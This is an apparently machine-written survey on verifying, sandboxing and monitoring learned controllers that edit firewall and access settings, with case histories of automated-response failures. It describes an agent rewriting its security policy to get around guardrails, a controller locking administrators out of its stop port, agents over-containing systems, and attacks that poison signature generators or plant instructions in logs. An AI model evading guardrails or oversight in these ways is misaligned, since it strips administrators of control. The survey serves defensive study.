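# Verifying and monitoring learned controllers that change security settings

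## What a learned controller of security settings is

A learned controller of security settings is a program that changes who or what may reach, read, run or alter things on a computer network, and that chooses those changes based on training rather than rules a person wrote. The settings include firewall rules, access permissions, sign-in policies and the switch that cuts a single machine off from everything else. Administrators edit these by hand, and many organisations also run playbooks, which are fixed scripts that automatically isolate or rebuild a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. A playbook's author can read it and say what it will do for any given alert, but nobody can do this by reading a neural network's weights, so anyone who uses a neural network as the controller needs other grounds for trusting its changes.

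Most of the research has used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, reported that research agents could add firewall rules, block addresses and isolate machines, but that nobody used them in practice. That seems to have changed little for reinforcement learning. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, knew of no response policy in production that had come from it. Vendors already offer language-model agents, most of which leave the last step to a person. Cisco describes an agent that drafts firewall policy for review, and Microsoft's sign-in policy agent needs an administrator's permission to create a new policy, even one that only records what it would have blocked. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, advises security teams to grant authority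 for one kind of action at a time, and to give each grant a named owner and an expiry date.

### The running example

The examples from here on use a small company's network, which has a web server for customers, a database behind it, a staff network and guest Wi-Fi. Staff machines, including the administrators', have addresses that begin with 10.1 (written 10.1.0.0/16). Guest devices have addresses that begin with 10.9 (10.9.0.0/16).

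One firewall separates these parts from each other and from the internet. It holds an ordered list of rules, each of which allows or denies traffic from some addresses to others on some ports (a port is a number that identifies which of a machine's services the traffic is for). The firewall applies the first rule that matches each new connection, and refuses the connection if no rule matches. A learned controller may add, remove and reorder the rules. The controller has its own management port, through which administrators send it commands, including the command to stop.

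### The control loop

The controller runs in a cycle. It receives telemetry (logs, metrics, traces and alerts), estimates the situation from it, and chooses an action based on that estimate. The action changes a setting, the changed network produces new telemetry, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the log shows that a guest laptop at 10.9.4.17 has tried forty ports on the web server in a minute. The controller estimates that the laptop is infected and puts a rule at the top of the list that denies all traffic from that address. The firewall loads the rule, and the alerts stop. The rule may have stopped the attack, but the attacker may also have moved to another address, or a badly written rule may have cut off the sensor that was sending the alerts. Each action changes the evidence for the next one, which is a large part of why one error in this loop can lead to more.

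The controller often has to estimate the network's state from very little data. In *CAGE 2*, a widely used simulated network for training defenders, the defender receives 52 bits per step, four for each of 13 machines in three subnets, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). This is a small fraction of the network's state, since a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte. Researchers therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the true state s is hidden and the controller acts on a belief about it, b(s) = P(s | all observations and actions so far). The accuracy of that belief is limited by the detectors that supply the observations. By default, the CAGE 2 simulator showed the defender every move the attacker made. Oesch and colleagues instead used detection rates they considered realistic, such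 as a 5% chance of detecting a new attacker session, and concluded that a policy trained on the wrong rates may fail on a real network.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy is a function from observations to actions. At each step of training it picks an action and receives a new observation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

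in which the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give typical figures: −2 when an attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring a machine, +0.1 for leaving the network alone. A total of this sort contains prices and no prohibitions. Designers who want the database closed to guests at all times can put a heavy penalty on opening it, and a policy that maximises the total will still open it wherever the expected gain is larger.

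A controller that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, so it is normally trained in a simulator. Hicks and colleagues give two reasons why controllers perform worse when moved to a real network. The simulated machines, users and attackers may behave differently from real ones, and the designers may have translated the network badly into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A policy can also learn quirks of the simulator, scoring very well there but acting unpredictably outside it.

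*Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Godin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, ZT-AIR, which was trained and tested entirely in simulation. In the main simulator, one policy selects a subnet and a second selects an action within it: require a fresh sign-in, revoke a machine's outbound access, restrict its inbound connections, isolate it, plant a decoy, or do nothing. In another simulator, ZT-AIR can also block traffic from a contractor network and allow it again. On a 15-machine network, its actions caused 28% as much disruption to normal work as those of a similar agent limited to decoys and full isolation.

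That figure depends on disruption ratings that the designers assigned to each action in advance, because the main simulator does not show users' traffic. They rated isolation "high" and restricting inbound connections "low", and security practitioners reviewed the ratings. In the other simulator, which does track whether users' work succeeds, ZT-AIR disrupted users about as little as the comparison agent did and was better at stopping attacks.

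### Language-model agents with tools

A language-model agent takes in text, such as logs, alerts and a task description, and produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into commands and feeds the results back. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways such an agent can access a cloud provider's settings: a programming library, a command line, a file that declares the desired state of the whole system, and the provider's web pages. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are out of date, but one cause of failure is still relevant. The agent that used declaration files succeeded in only a third of its updates, which the researchers attributed partly to the record of the existing system not fitting into the model's input.

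All four routes end in the same calls to the provider, so the credentials behind those calls determine what the agent can access. The two kinds of controller differ most in the actions available to them. A reinforcement-learning policy has a fixed set of actions, and adding one usually means retraining the policy. A language-model agent can write any command its credentials permit, including ones its designers never thought of.

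In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), several such agents work on an emulated company network that runs the real software of commercial firewalls and routers. One agent proposes a defence against a known attack, another writes it as device commands, and a third criticises the commands before the test. The researchers then replay the attack and check that machines can still ping one another and load a page from the internet. They made 1,782 attempts with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. When the work was fully divided among agents, 46.7% of the changes both hindered the attack and preserved connectivity, against 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. The connectivity check is limited, because a rule that cut a web server off from its database would pass as long as pings got through. People, not the agents, apply successful changes to a production network.

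### Degrees of self-modification

A controller's ability to change itself matters as much as its ability to change the network. At the lowest degree, a controller changes only the settings of other systems, as Frydman and colleagues' agents do with routers, so strictly speaking it does not modify itself.

One degree up, the controller changes its own permissions or the policy that determines which of its actions go through. This can be deliberate and useful. In the system that *AIR* (2026) describes, an agent that has caused an incident goes through containment and recovery, and the system then derives new guardrail rules and applies them to all of the agent's later plans. Such changes can also let the controller evade its restrictions. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in March 2026 that a firm had given an agent its security policy and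 the agent had rewritten the policy to get around the guardrails. The account, in SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), names neither the firm nor the agent, so it is only an anecdote.

At the highest degree, the controller changes its own instructions, memory or weights. Training does this by definition, and some designs continue it for a long time. The defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), for example, refits its internal model of an emulated network throughout training. If a controller also changes itself after deployment, anything proved or measured about the earlier version may not hold for the new one.

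A controller can easily cross the border between the lower two degrees by accident, without any plan to escape oversight. On the example network, the controller's management port sits behind the same firewall that the controller edits. If a rule meant to contain one infected staff laptop has the wrong prefix length and blocks all of 10.1.0.0/16, it also locks out every administrator who could have told the controller to stop.

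### When a controller misunderstands a setting

The worry that a controller changes settings it "does not fully understand" can be made testable without any claim about minds. The controller misunderstands a setting if, in some state the network can reach, it wrongly predicts the effect of changing that setting.

Suppose a firewall has a rule that denies guests access to the database. The firewall already refuses whatever no rule allows, so the deny rule looks redundant, and the controller removes it to shorten the list. The controller predicts that nothing will change. That is correct on most days, but during a data migration a technician adds a temporary rule, lower in the list, that lets every address beginning with 10 reach the database. Guests have such addresses. With the deny rule gone, the temporary rule is the first to match their traffic, so the guest Wi-Fi can reach the database.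 The controller fails the test if even one such state is reachable, however many correct predictions it has made in other states.

Rice and colleagues found a clear example in *CAGE 4*, a later simulator in the same series as CAGE 2. If a defender issues an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator drops the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was to restore a machine. The documented observations don't include whether the defender is busy, so a controller that relies on them can't directly tell whether a machine was restored or the order was dropped. KEEP, one of the benchmark's two reference defenders, has an extra check that reads this missing information. When the researchers switched the check off, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points per episode from its normal level of about −191. Almost all of the drop came from penalties for orders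 sent while the defender was busy.

Applying the test requires a prediction to compare with the outcome, and some language-model agents write one down. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) presents a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model that infers how far recovery has progressed, proposes several actions, forecasts the alerts and progress that would follow each, and takes the action with the shortest forecast recovery. If the real alerts differ from the forecast, the system revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and then plans again. On published incident logs, it reached recovery up to 23% faster than much larger general models. However, it compares only the type and priority of alerts, so a mistake that sets off no alert produces no mismatch. For example, opening the database to guests would go undetected until a guest used that access.

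Many reinforcement-learning policies give a tester even less to check. Their training usually produces a single number, an estimate of future reward, and no forecast of which connections will pass. The tester has to compare the result of an action with the effect described in its documentation.

### Safety properties and the three invariants

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and no later behaviour can undo it. "No guest ever connects to the database" is a safety property. "The controller eventually isolates every infected machine" is not, because at any given moment the isolation could still happen later.

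The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state. The example network has three:

- (A) No guest or internet address can reach the database.
- (B) Customers can reach the web server on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
- (C) Administrators can reach the controller's management port and stop the controller.

As invariants, B and C rule out bad states, such as a rule list that refuses a customer's connection, although they can look like requirements that something good happen. They are also needed because a firewall that denies everything satisfies A, so a controller constrained only by A could block all traffic and stop the company from doing business.

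The second half of C is whether the controller stops when an administrator orders it to, which no firewall rule can settle. An administrator may reach the port and send the order, but the controller may carry on anyway. Ordinary products already have this problem. Microsoft warns in its documentation for its sign-in policy agent that nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started.

### Verification, sandboxing and monitoring

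Three types of safeguard can protect these invariants. They differ in when they act and what they guarantee, as the removal of the deny rule during the migration week shows.

Formal verification, done before the change goes live, mathematically proves that a model of the system satisfies a property in every case the model covers. Given the rule list and the proposed removal, a checker would find that A no longer holds and return a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.9.0.1 to the database. If it found none, the proof would cover every address and port, but not anything missing from the model, such as a forgotten cable that bypasses the firewall.

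Sandboxing also checks a change beforehand, by trying it where a mistake does no harm, as Frydman and colleagues do on their emulated network. It can expose faults in real device software that a mathematical model omits, but it checks only the cases that somebody tried. The hole shows up only if a tester sends traffic from a guest address and the copy includes the technician's temporary rule, which a copy from the week before would not.

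Monitoring happens while the system runs. A monitor on the database's connection log would report the first guest to get in, whichever rule or cable let the guest through, provided that the log is complete and the controller has not altered it. By then the invariant has already failed, and operators can only limit the damage. A shield also works while the system runs, removing dangerous actions from the controller's options before it can take them, but like a proof, it relies on a model of the network.

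## How earlier automated security responses worked and failed

For more than twenty years, programs have changed security settings without waiting for a person. Most followed fixed rules, but some derived new blocking rules from the traffic they observed, and these are the closest precedents for learned controllers. Few learned controllers have run in production, so much of the evidence about what happens when a program acts on the telemetry it collects comes from these older systems. Attackers could often write part of the telemetry that the older systems acted on.

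### Blocking rules derived from traffic

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, usually by exploiting a flaw in server software. In the early 2000s, experts studied each new worm by hand and wrote a signature for it, a pattern of bytes that a filter could look for and block. This took hours or days, by which time a fast worm had already spread.

Signature generators automated the job of finding byte patterns that identify an attack. A typical one collected suspicious traffic, such as anything sent to a honeypot (a decoy machine with no legitimate users) or from an address that had scanned many others. It then searched for strings of bytes that the samples shared, and a filter at the edge of the network could drop any traffic containing them. *Honeycomb* (2003), an early generator, produced full signatures for Slammer and Code Red II, two of the worst worms of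 the time.

A worm can evade a simple signature by encrypting itself differently in every copy. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) surveyed more than fifteen software flaws and found that an attack on nearly any of them must still contain certain fixed strings of bytes, such as a protocol keyword or part of the memory address that hijacks the server. Each string is too short and common to block by itself, so Polygraph's signatures combined several. One type of signature required every string to be present. Another scored each string by how much more often it appeared in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic, and blocked anything whose total score passed a threshold.

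### The allergy attack

Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that an attacker could make a signature generator block its owner's legitimate traffic. Suppose the example company has such a generator. An attacker scans the network from a machine they control until the generator treats that machine as infected. The machine then sends requests that resemble those of ordinary customers, such as requests for the order page. The generator finds the bytes these requests share and writes a rule against them, and the filter starts blocking customers. This violates Invariant B, that customers can reach the web server, even though the attacker never broke into anything and the generator worked as designed.

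Allergy attacks can succeed even when a system tests each new rule against a corpus, a stored sample of normal traffic, and discards any rule that matches too much of it. In 2007 experiments on Polygraph and a similar generator, Hamsa, improved versions of these attacks got past the check and blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

A corpus of past traffic lacks strings that legitimate traffic will only start to use later, such as a new date or the address of a new page. The check must also tolerate some matches, because a few odd recordings would otherwise cause good rules to be rejected. An attacker can therefore try to trigger many rules that each block a little legitimate traffic. Updating the corpus more often helps with new strings but gives the attacker a chance to plant samples in it, so Polygraph proposed using an old recording.

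### Correctly labelled but hostile samples

Attackers could also stop a generator from learning a useful rule. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) had a worm send a fake companion with each copy of itself. The fake resembled the real copy but lacked the bytes needed for the attack, so the generator learned the wrong similarities. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, but 50% was enough to defeat it when the noise was deliberate.

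A stricter detector could keep such fakes out by accepting only samples that actually hijack a server. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked their own earlier system and showed that this would not be enough. In their "dropped red herring" attack, every copy of the worm is genuine and correctly labeled, but each also carries 400 useless strings. Because the strings appear in every sample, the generator requires all of them in its signature. The worm then leaves one string out of new copies, and the signature catches nothing until the generator receives one of those copies and issues an update. The worm then drops another string.

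They estimated the damage with a simple model. A million machines are vulnerable, the generator monitors 1,000 addresses, and the worm tries addresses at random. Between one sample reaching the generator and the next, the worm infects about 0.1% of the vulnerable machines that remain. After s samples the infected share is therefore about

1 − 0.999ˢ

The worm infects 0.5% of the machines (4,990) if the generator needs five samples to find the right signature, and 33% (330,000) if it needs 400. The model assumes that each new signature reaches every filter instantly, which favours the defender.

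Polygraph's scoring signatures resisted this attack but were vulnerable to another. Each copy of the worm includes only a fraction of the strings found in some uncommon type of legitimate request, and the generator learns that these strings are suspicious. A legitimate request of that type contains all of them, so it can score higher than the worm. Any threshold low enough to stop the worm also blocks those requests, and more samples don't help. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could choose which legitimate requests to have blocked, which gives the same result as an allergy attack.

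A better algorithm could reduce these problems but not remove them. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) modelled the true signature as n strings, each hidden among r candidates that look equally plausible to the generator. The generator classifies one sample at a time and then learns the correct answer. They proved that an attacker can force any deterministic algorithm to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. With five strings and 100 candidates for each, that is at least 33 mistakes.

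The bounds get much worse when only one kind of mistake is allowed. In the same example, an attacker can force a generator that must never block legitimate traffic to miss 495 attacks, and can force one that must never miss an attack to block legitimate traffic almost ten billion times. Requiring an automatic blocker never to block a customer could therefore let an attacker get many attacks past it.

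The mistakes eventually stop as long as the attacker can't change the true signature, and the theorem's bounds are much weaker if the signature's strings rarely occur together in normal traffic. The theorem is a reason for caution about controllers that keep retraining on traffic an attacker can write, but it doesn't directly cover a policy that stops learning before deployment.

Some researchers avoided the problem by studying what an attack did to the server instead of looking for patterns in the attack's bytes. *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* (Liang and Sekar, 2005) describes a system called COVERS. After an attack crashes a protected program, COVERS examines the program's memory to find the message, and the part of it, that caused the crash. It then writes a rule about the underlying flaw, such as "this field must not be longer than 200 characters". Useless strings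 elsewhere in the message don't affect the rule.

COVERS usually needed only one attack sample and produced a rule in tens of milliseconds. In tests, it stopped every attack without blocking legitimate requests, and protected servers withstood repeated attacks at ten or more times the rate that unprotected servers could. It covers only attacks that corrupt a program's memory, and it misses some of those. It cannot respond to the use of a stolen password, for example, because that causes no crash for it to examine.

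### Blocking source addresses

A simpler response is to block the address an attack seems to come from, as the controller did with the guest laptop in the running example. This can fail because a packet's sender fills in its source address. Ferguson and Senie (2000) warned in *Network Ingress Filtering* that an attacker could forge an innocent organisation's address, and that an administrator who blocked it would unwittingly become the attacker's accomplice.

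Attackers could exploit automatic blocking to shut out legitimate users. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2003-1527* (2003), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, attackers could use forged packets to make two BlackICE security products block addresses of their choice. Network Computing, a trade magazine, described a hypothetical case in which one person forged packets from every address owned by AOL, then a very large internet provider, causing a defender's equipment to block all of AOL's customers.

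Forging a source address works best with traffic that needs no reply. To open an ordinary web connection, the two machines must exchange messages, and the server's answer goes to the forged address, where the attacker normally can't read it. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* therefore advised never blocking an address because of traffic outside an established connection. It also recommended keeping blocks brief, since many addresses pass from one customer to another.

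Ferguson and Senie proposed that each network drop outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong to it. On the example network, the firewall would accept packets from the guest Wi-Fi only if their source address begins with 10.9. A guest could still pose as another guest but not as an administrator, and so couldn't trick the controller into violating invariant C by blocking the administrator's machine.

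Some tools read addresses from log files instead of packets, and attackers found a way to forge those too. *Log injection* (Daniel Cid, 2007) examined DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban, three free programs that watched a server's login records and blocked any address with too many failures. The records included text supplied by whoever was trying to connect. An outsider could write that text to look like a failed login from another address, and the tool would block that address. An outsider could also make DenyHosts block every address from logging in.

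The cause was a loose search pattern, which accepted the tell-tale words anywhere in a line. The year before, a different researcher had reported a similar trick that hid an address in the user name. Cid (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, explained that DenyHosts and fail2ban had closed that route, but the new attack used another kind of log line. The makers of BlockHosts and fail2ban fixed their programs, while DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published. This problem is harder for language-model agents that read logs, because no search pattern separates the data they read from the instructions they follow.

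### The base-rate problem

Automatic blocking also goes wrong without any trickery, simply because attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, and a controller blocks something at every alarm. The expected numbers of daily actions are

right: 0.99 × 20 = 19.8

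wrong: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

Only about 2% of the controller's actions are right. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, when a false alarm usually wasted some of an analyst's time. If a controller acts on a false alarm, a customer may be unable to place an order.

Detecting every attack would barely help, because it would add only one correct action every five days and leave the thousand wrong ones. For half of the actions to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

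In theory, if the controller acts only when a second such detector agrees with the first, and their errors are independent, it takes about one wrong action a day and still catches 19.6 of the 20 malicious events. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag an unusual but legitimate overnight backup as data theft.

Shorter blocks also limit the harm from wrong decisions, although they don't make the controller more accurate. If the thousand wrong blocks are spread evenly through the day on different addresses, about 42 are in force at any moment when each lasts an hour, and about 1,000 when each lasts a day.

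### Legitimate files in quarantine

An antivirus program with a very low false-alarm rate per file can still do enormous damage, because a single misclassified file may exist on millions of machines. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus product to misclassify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as malware. On many computers running a then-common version of Windows XP, the product quarantined the file, and the machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The average false-alarm rate per file would have hidden the problem, because the product had scanned so many other files correctly.

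In September 2012, a product from Sophos, another antivirus company, identified several programs' update tools as malware, including its own. If customers had set it to move or delete suspicious files, it could disable the tool that would have downloaded the correction. This is the same kind of accident as a controller blocking its own management port, and it happened without a learned component or an attacker.

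### Two outages caused by security data

CrowdStrike sells a sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends out small data files that define what the sensor looks for, so that it can respond to new threats without a new version of the program. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the machines that received it. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems got stuck in restart loops.

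CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) gives a mismatch in input fields as the immediate cause of the crash. The file had 21 fields, but the sensor expected 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its memory area and crashed Windows. Earlier files of the same type had worked in production.

CrowdStrike checked its files before release, but SC Media UK reported that the checking program also wrongly assumed the sensor would receive 21 values, so the file passed. Testing missed the error too, because no test required the 21st field to match a specific value. When a field is a wildcard, meaning it accepts anything, the sensor doesn't need to read the value.

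The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which stopped more machines from crashing. Many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check on that number when it builds the sensor, and made the sensor check the bounds of the data before reading it (The Hacker News, 2024). The company also began releasing such files in stages.

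Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is closer to the subject of learned controllers, because the faulty file fed a machine-learning model. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its Bot Management system scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model uses the request properties listed in a "feature file", which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes to keep up with changes in bots' behaviour.

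That day, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. According to a post-mortem by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, quoted in Willison (2025), the change made the database return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the feature file. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine on its network. The file exceeded a size limit in the software that handles traffic, causing it to crash, and visitors to many websites got error pages. The company's older traffic software kept running but scored every request as certainly coming from a bot, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked human visitors.

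The outage looked enough like an attack that Cloudflare's staff at first suspected one. The company later concluded that no malicious activity was involved (Krebs on Security, 2025). Engineers stopped distributing new files, restored an earlier good one and restarted the software. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30 UTC and everything by 17:06, according to *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), a summary of the post-mortem. Cloudflare said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from its users, and add more switches for turning a feature off everywhere at once.

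The permission change fits the earlier definition of misunderstanding a setting. The engineers predicted its effect on who could read the database but wrongly assumed that an existing query would still return the same output. A check on the permissions alone would have found nothing wrong.

### Where automation succeeded

Automatic response can also work well. The best public tests are two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2016 final of one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines found flaws in unfamiliar software, attacked one another and repaired their own programs without human help.

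The scoring penalized careless repairs. In each round, a machine's score for each program was the product of its scores for availability, security and success in attacking others. Security counted as 2 if no rival had broken into the program and 1 if any had. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, which reduced its score for that round to zero. A patch that slowed the program or broke some of its functions also lowered its availability afterwards.

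Under these rules, a flawless patch for a program that rivals attack in every round gains more points than it loses if more than one further round remains. If nobody attacks the program, the patch only loses points. The winner, Mayhem, weighed the downsides of a patch before installing it. It malfunctioned partway through the contest but won because of the lead it had already built. Reward functions for learned controllers can include a similar penalty for downtime, but only if the downtime is actually measured.

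DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, applied language models to much larger programs. Seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Language models have improved a great deal since, so current systems may be able to do better.

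In both contests, the organisers could test whether a patched program still worked. A company rarely has a comparable test for its firewall. Without written requirements such as invariants A to C, a controller can judge a new rule only by whether anyone complains.

Evidence from ordinary networks comes mostly from vendors. Microsoft sells a service that automatically isolates machines and disables accounts during an attack. In 2024 the company reported that the share of ransomware attacks reaching the point of encrypting files had fallen more than threefold in two years, and partly credited the service. The fall may well be real, but the figure is Microsoft's own and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from automatic containment. It also leaves out how many healthy machines and innocent users the service cut off.

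## How a controller breaks security without an attacker

A learned controller can break security even when nobody feeds it false data. In the cases below, an intruder may still be on the network but isn't manipulating the controller. Security breaks when the controller mispredicts what a setting does, can't see the network's state, pursues an incomplete goal, works on a network unlike the one it trained on, or makes a change that conflicts with somebody else's.

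### Settings that depend on other settings

A firewall rule's effect depends on its position among the other rules. Suppose the example company's firewall has a rule that lets anyone reach the web server on port 443, and the controller wants to block 203.0.113.20, which is sending a lot of requests. If the controller puts its deny rule below the existing rule, the firewall matches the allow rule first and the web traffic still gets through. If it puts the deny rule at the top, the firewall blocks everyone who uses that address.

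Blocking one IP address can cut off many people. Many internet providers have fewer addresses than customers, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind each one. Company proxies and VPNs also put many users behind one address. Suppose 203.0.113.20 is a proxy with 2,000 of the company's customers behind it, each of whom loads a page every ten minutes. The firewall receives 200 requests a minute from that address, and a controller trained on addresses with one household each could easily classify this legitimate traffic as an attack. It blocks the address and the alerts stop, but the block violates Invariant B, that customers can reach the web server.

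In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found signs of bias against shared IP addresses on Cloudflare's network. They trained a classifier to recognise addresses that internet providers share among customers, and compared these with other addresses. The median proportion of requests that looked automated was nearly the same in both groups (4.8% and 4.7%), and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). Even so, websites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often. A controller that counts requests per address would have the same bias. It would mostly harm users in countries with few addresses per user, many of which are in Africa and South Asia.

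Wildcards and inherited permissions cause similar trouble because they let a setting's effect change while the setting itself stays the same. A permission that covers every database whose name begins with "test" is harmless until someone copies the customer records into "test-customers". Inheritance can also make a change do less than intended. After the controller removes an account's permission to read a database, the account can still read it if it belongs to a group with the same permission.

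### Alerts and compromises

A controller receives alerts, and different situations can produce the same alerts. If a staff laptop generates forty failed sign-ins in a minute, someone may be guessing passwords, or the laptop's owner may have changed a password and left a mail program retrying the old one. If the log lines are identical, the controller has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

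It can still choose the cheaper mistake. Let p be the probability of an attack given these log lines, h the cost of isolating a healthy laptop and m the cost of leaving an infected one connected. Isolation has the lower expected cost when

p·m > (1 − p)·h, or p > h / (h + m).

If m is nine times h, the threshold is 10%. If 20% of such bursts are attacks, the controller should isolate the laptop every time, even though four out of five isolated laptops will be healthy. More training on the same log lines won't improve this. The controller needs another observation that distinguishes attacks from harmless bursts, such as whether the attempts used one user name or hundreds.

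Simulators can hide compromises as well. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that attacker and defender usually both move within one time step, and the defender sees only the result at the end. Suppose two machines are already compromised, and the attacker takes over a third that the defender restores in the same step. The defender still sees two compromised machines and can't tell that the third was ever taken over. A real intruder might have copied data from the third machine before it was restored.

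Language-model agents can gather more evidence before they act, but they often don't. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated incidents, with 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) extended the test to eight models. Every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also contained other things, with false-positive rates from 45% to 97.5%.

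These rates are not a reliable measure of current unprovoked error. Newer models have since replaced the ones Barnes named, and Barnes planted hostile instructions in some of the evidence, so the figures combine overreactions with errors caused by manipulation.

### Goals that leave something out

A controller can also do exactly what it is rewarded for and leave important machines undefended. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* by modifying the CAGE 2 simulator so that the reward left out three servers (a database, a web front end and a sign-in server). The trained agent earned the highest reward of any tested. Against an attacker who targeted those three servers, it did about as badly as an agent that only watched.

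To fix this, Mujtaba and colleagues added a bonus for actions that protected the servers missing from the reward. On the original 16-machine network, the agent then chose such actions about 91% of the time. On the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, that share fell towards zero. They suspect that the bonus became too rare a signal among so many possible states and actions.

A fixed rule worked better. It overrides the trained policy whenever one of the three servers shows signs of compromise, and with it the share of protective actions stayed at about 51% to 52% on networks of every size. But the rule reacts only after the damage has begun, and at least one step late.

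Adding more terms to a reward may not help. Bates and colleagues compared five reward schemes in two simulators, Yawning Titan, which had a simple chain of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. They trained 25 agents per scheme in each setting and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To make the comparison fair, they scored agents by the largest number of machines the attacker controlled at any point in each step, rather than by reward.

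| Reward | Machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for a fully safe step | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| −1 for a disastrous step | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Detailed prices for states and actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In Yawning Titan, a disaster means the loss of every machine. In MiniCAGE, it means the attacker disrupts the operational server, its main target. A step there counts as safe only if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. Punishing the agent only for disasters worked worst, because the agent has fewer disasters to learn from as it improves.

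The detailed reward in MiniCAGE, which is the standard one for CAGE 2, subtracts 1 point for restoring a machine and 0.1 for each step a user machine is compromised. Restoring a user machine therefore loses as many points as leaving it compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on this reward made 86 restorations per episode, mostly on the more valuable enterprise machines. Agents trained on the simple +1 reward made 66, mostly on user machines, where the attacker gets in. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines about 22 times per episode against agents trained on the detailed reward and 1.3 times against those trained on the simple one.

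Despite the simple reward's apparent advantage, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against agents trained on it, compared with 0.03 times against agents trained on the standard reward. The simple-reward agents' worst 5% of results were also worse. Under the simple reward, a step with one enterprise laptop compromised earns zero, the same as a step with the operational server down. The standard agents might well be the better choice for a company whose server runs a factory.

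Another omission was in the Yawning Titan simulator, which had no users to lose work when a machine was restored. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the simple reward restored a machine in all 100 steps, which was the best possible defence in that simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn that a simulator without ordinary users can teach an agent to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic.

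Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal, which largely remove disputes over how heavily to penalize individual actions. However, the recommendation depends on episodes that begin with a safe network, so that the agent can find the reward early in training. The advantage also shrank under harder conditions. When the order of moves was random and the network had 50 machines, even the best reward scheme left an average of 18 compromised.

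Instructions to a language-model agent can have the same gaps. For example, the instruction "Stop the alerts from the guest Wi-Fi" doesn't forbid the agent from switching off the sensor, or from removing its own restrictions if they get in the way.

### Networks unlike the training network

Many reinforcement-learning agents receive a network as a list in which each position stands for one machine. If the database was seventh during training, the agent learns to protect whatever machine is seventh, which may be a printer on another network.

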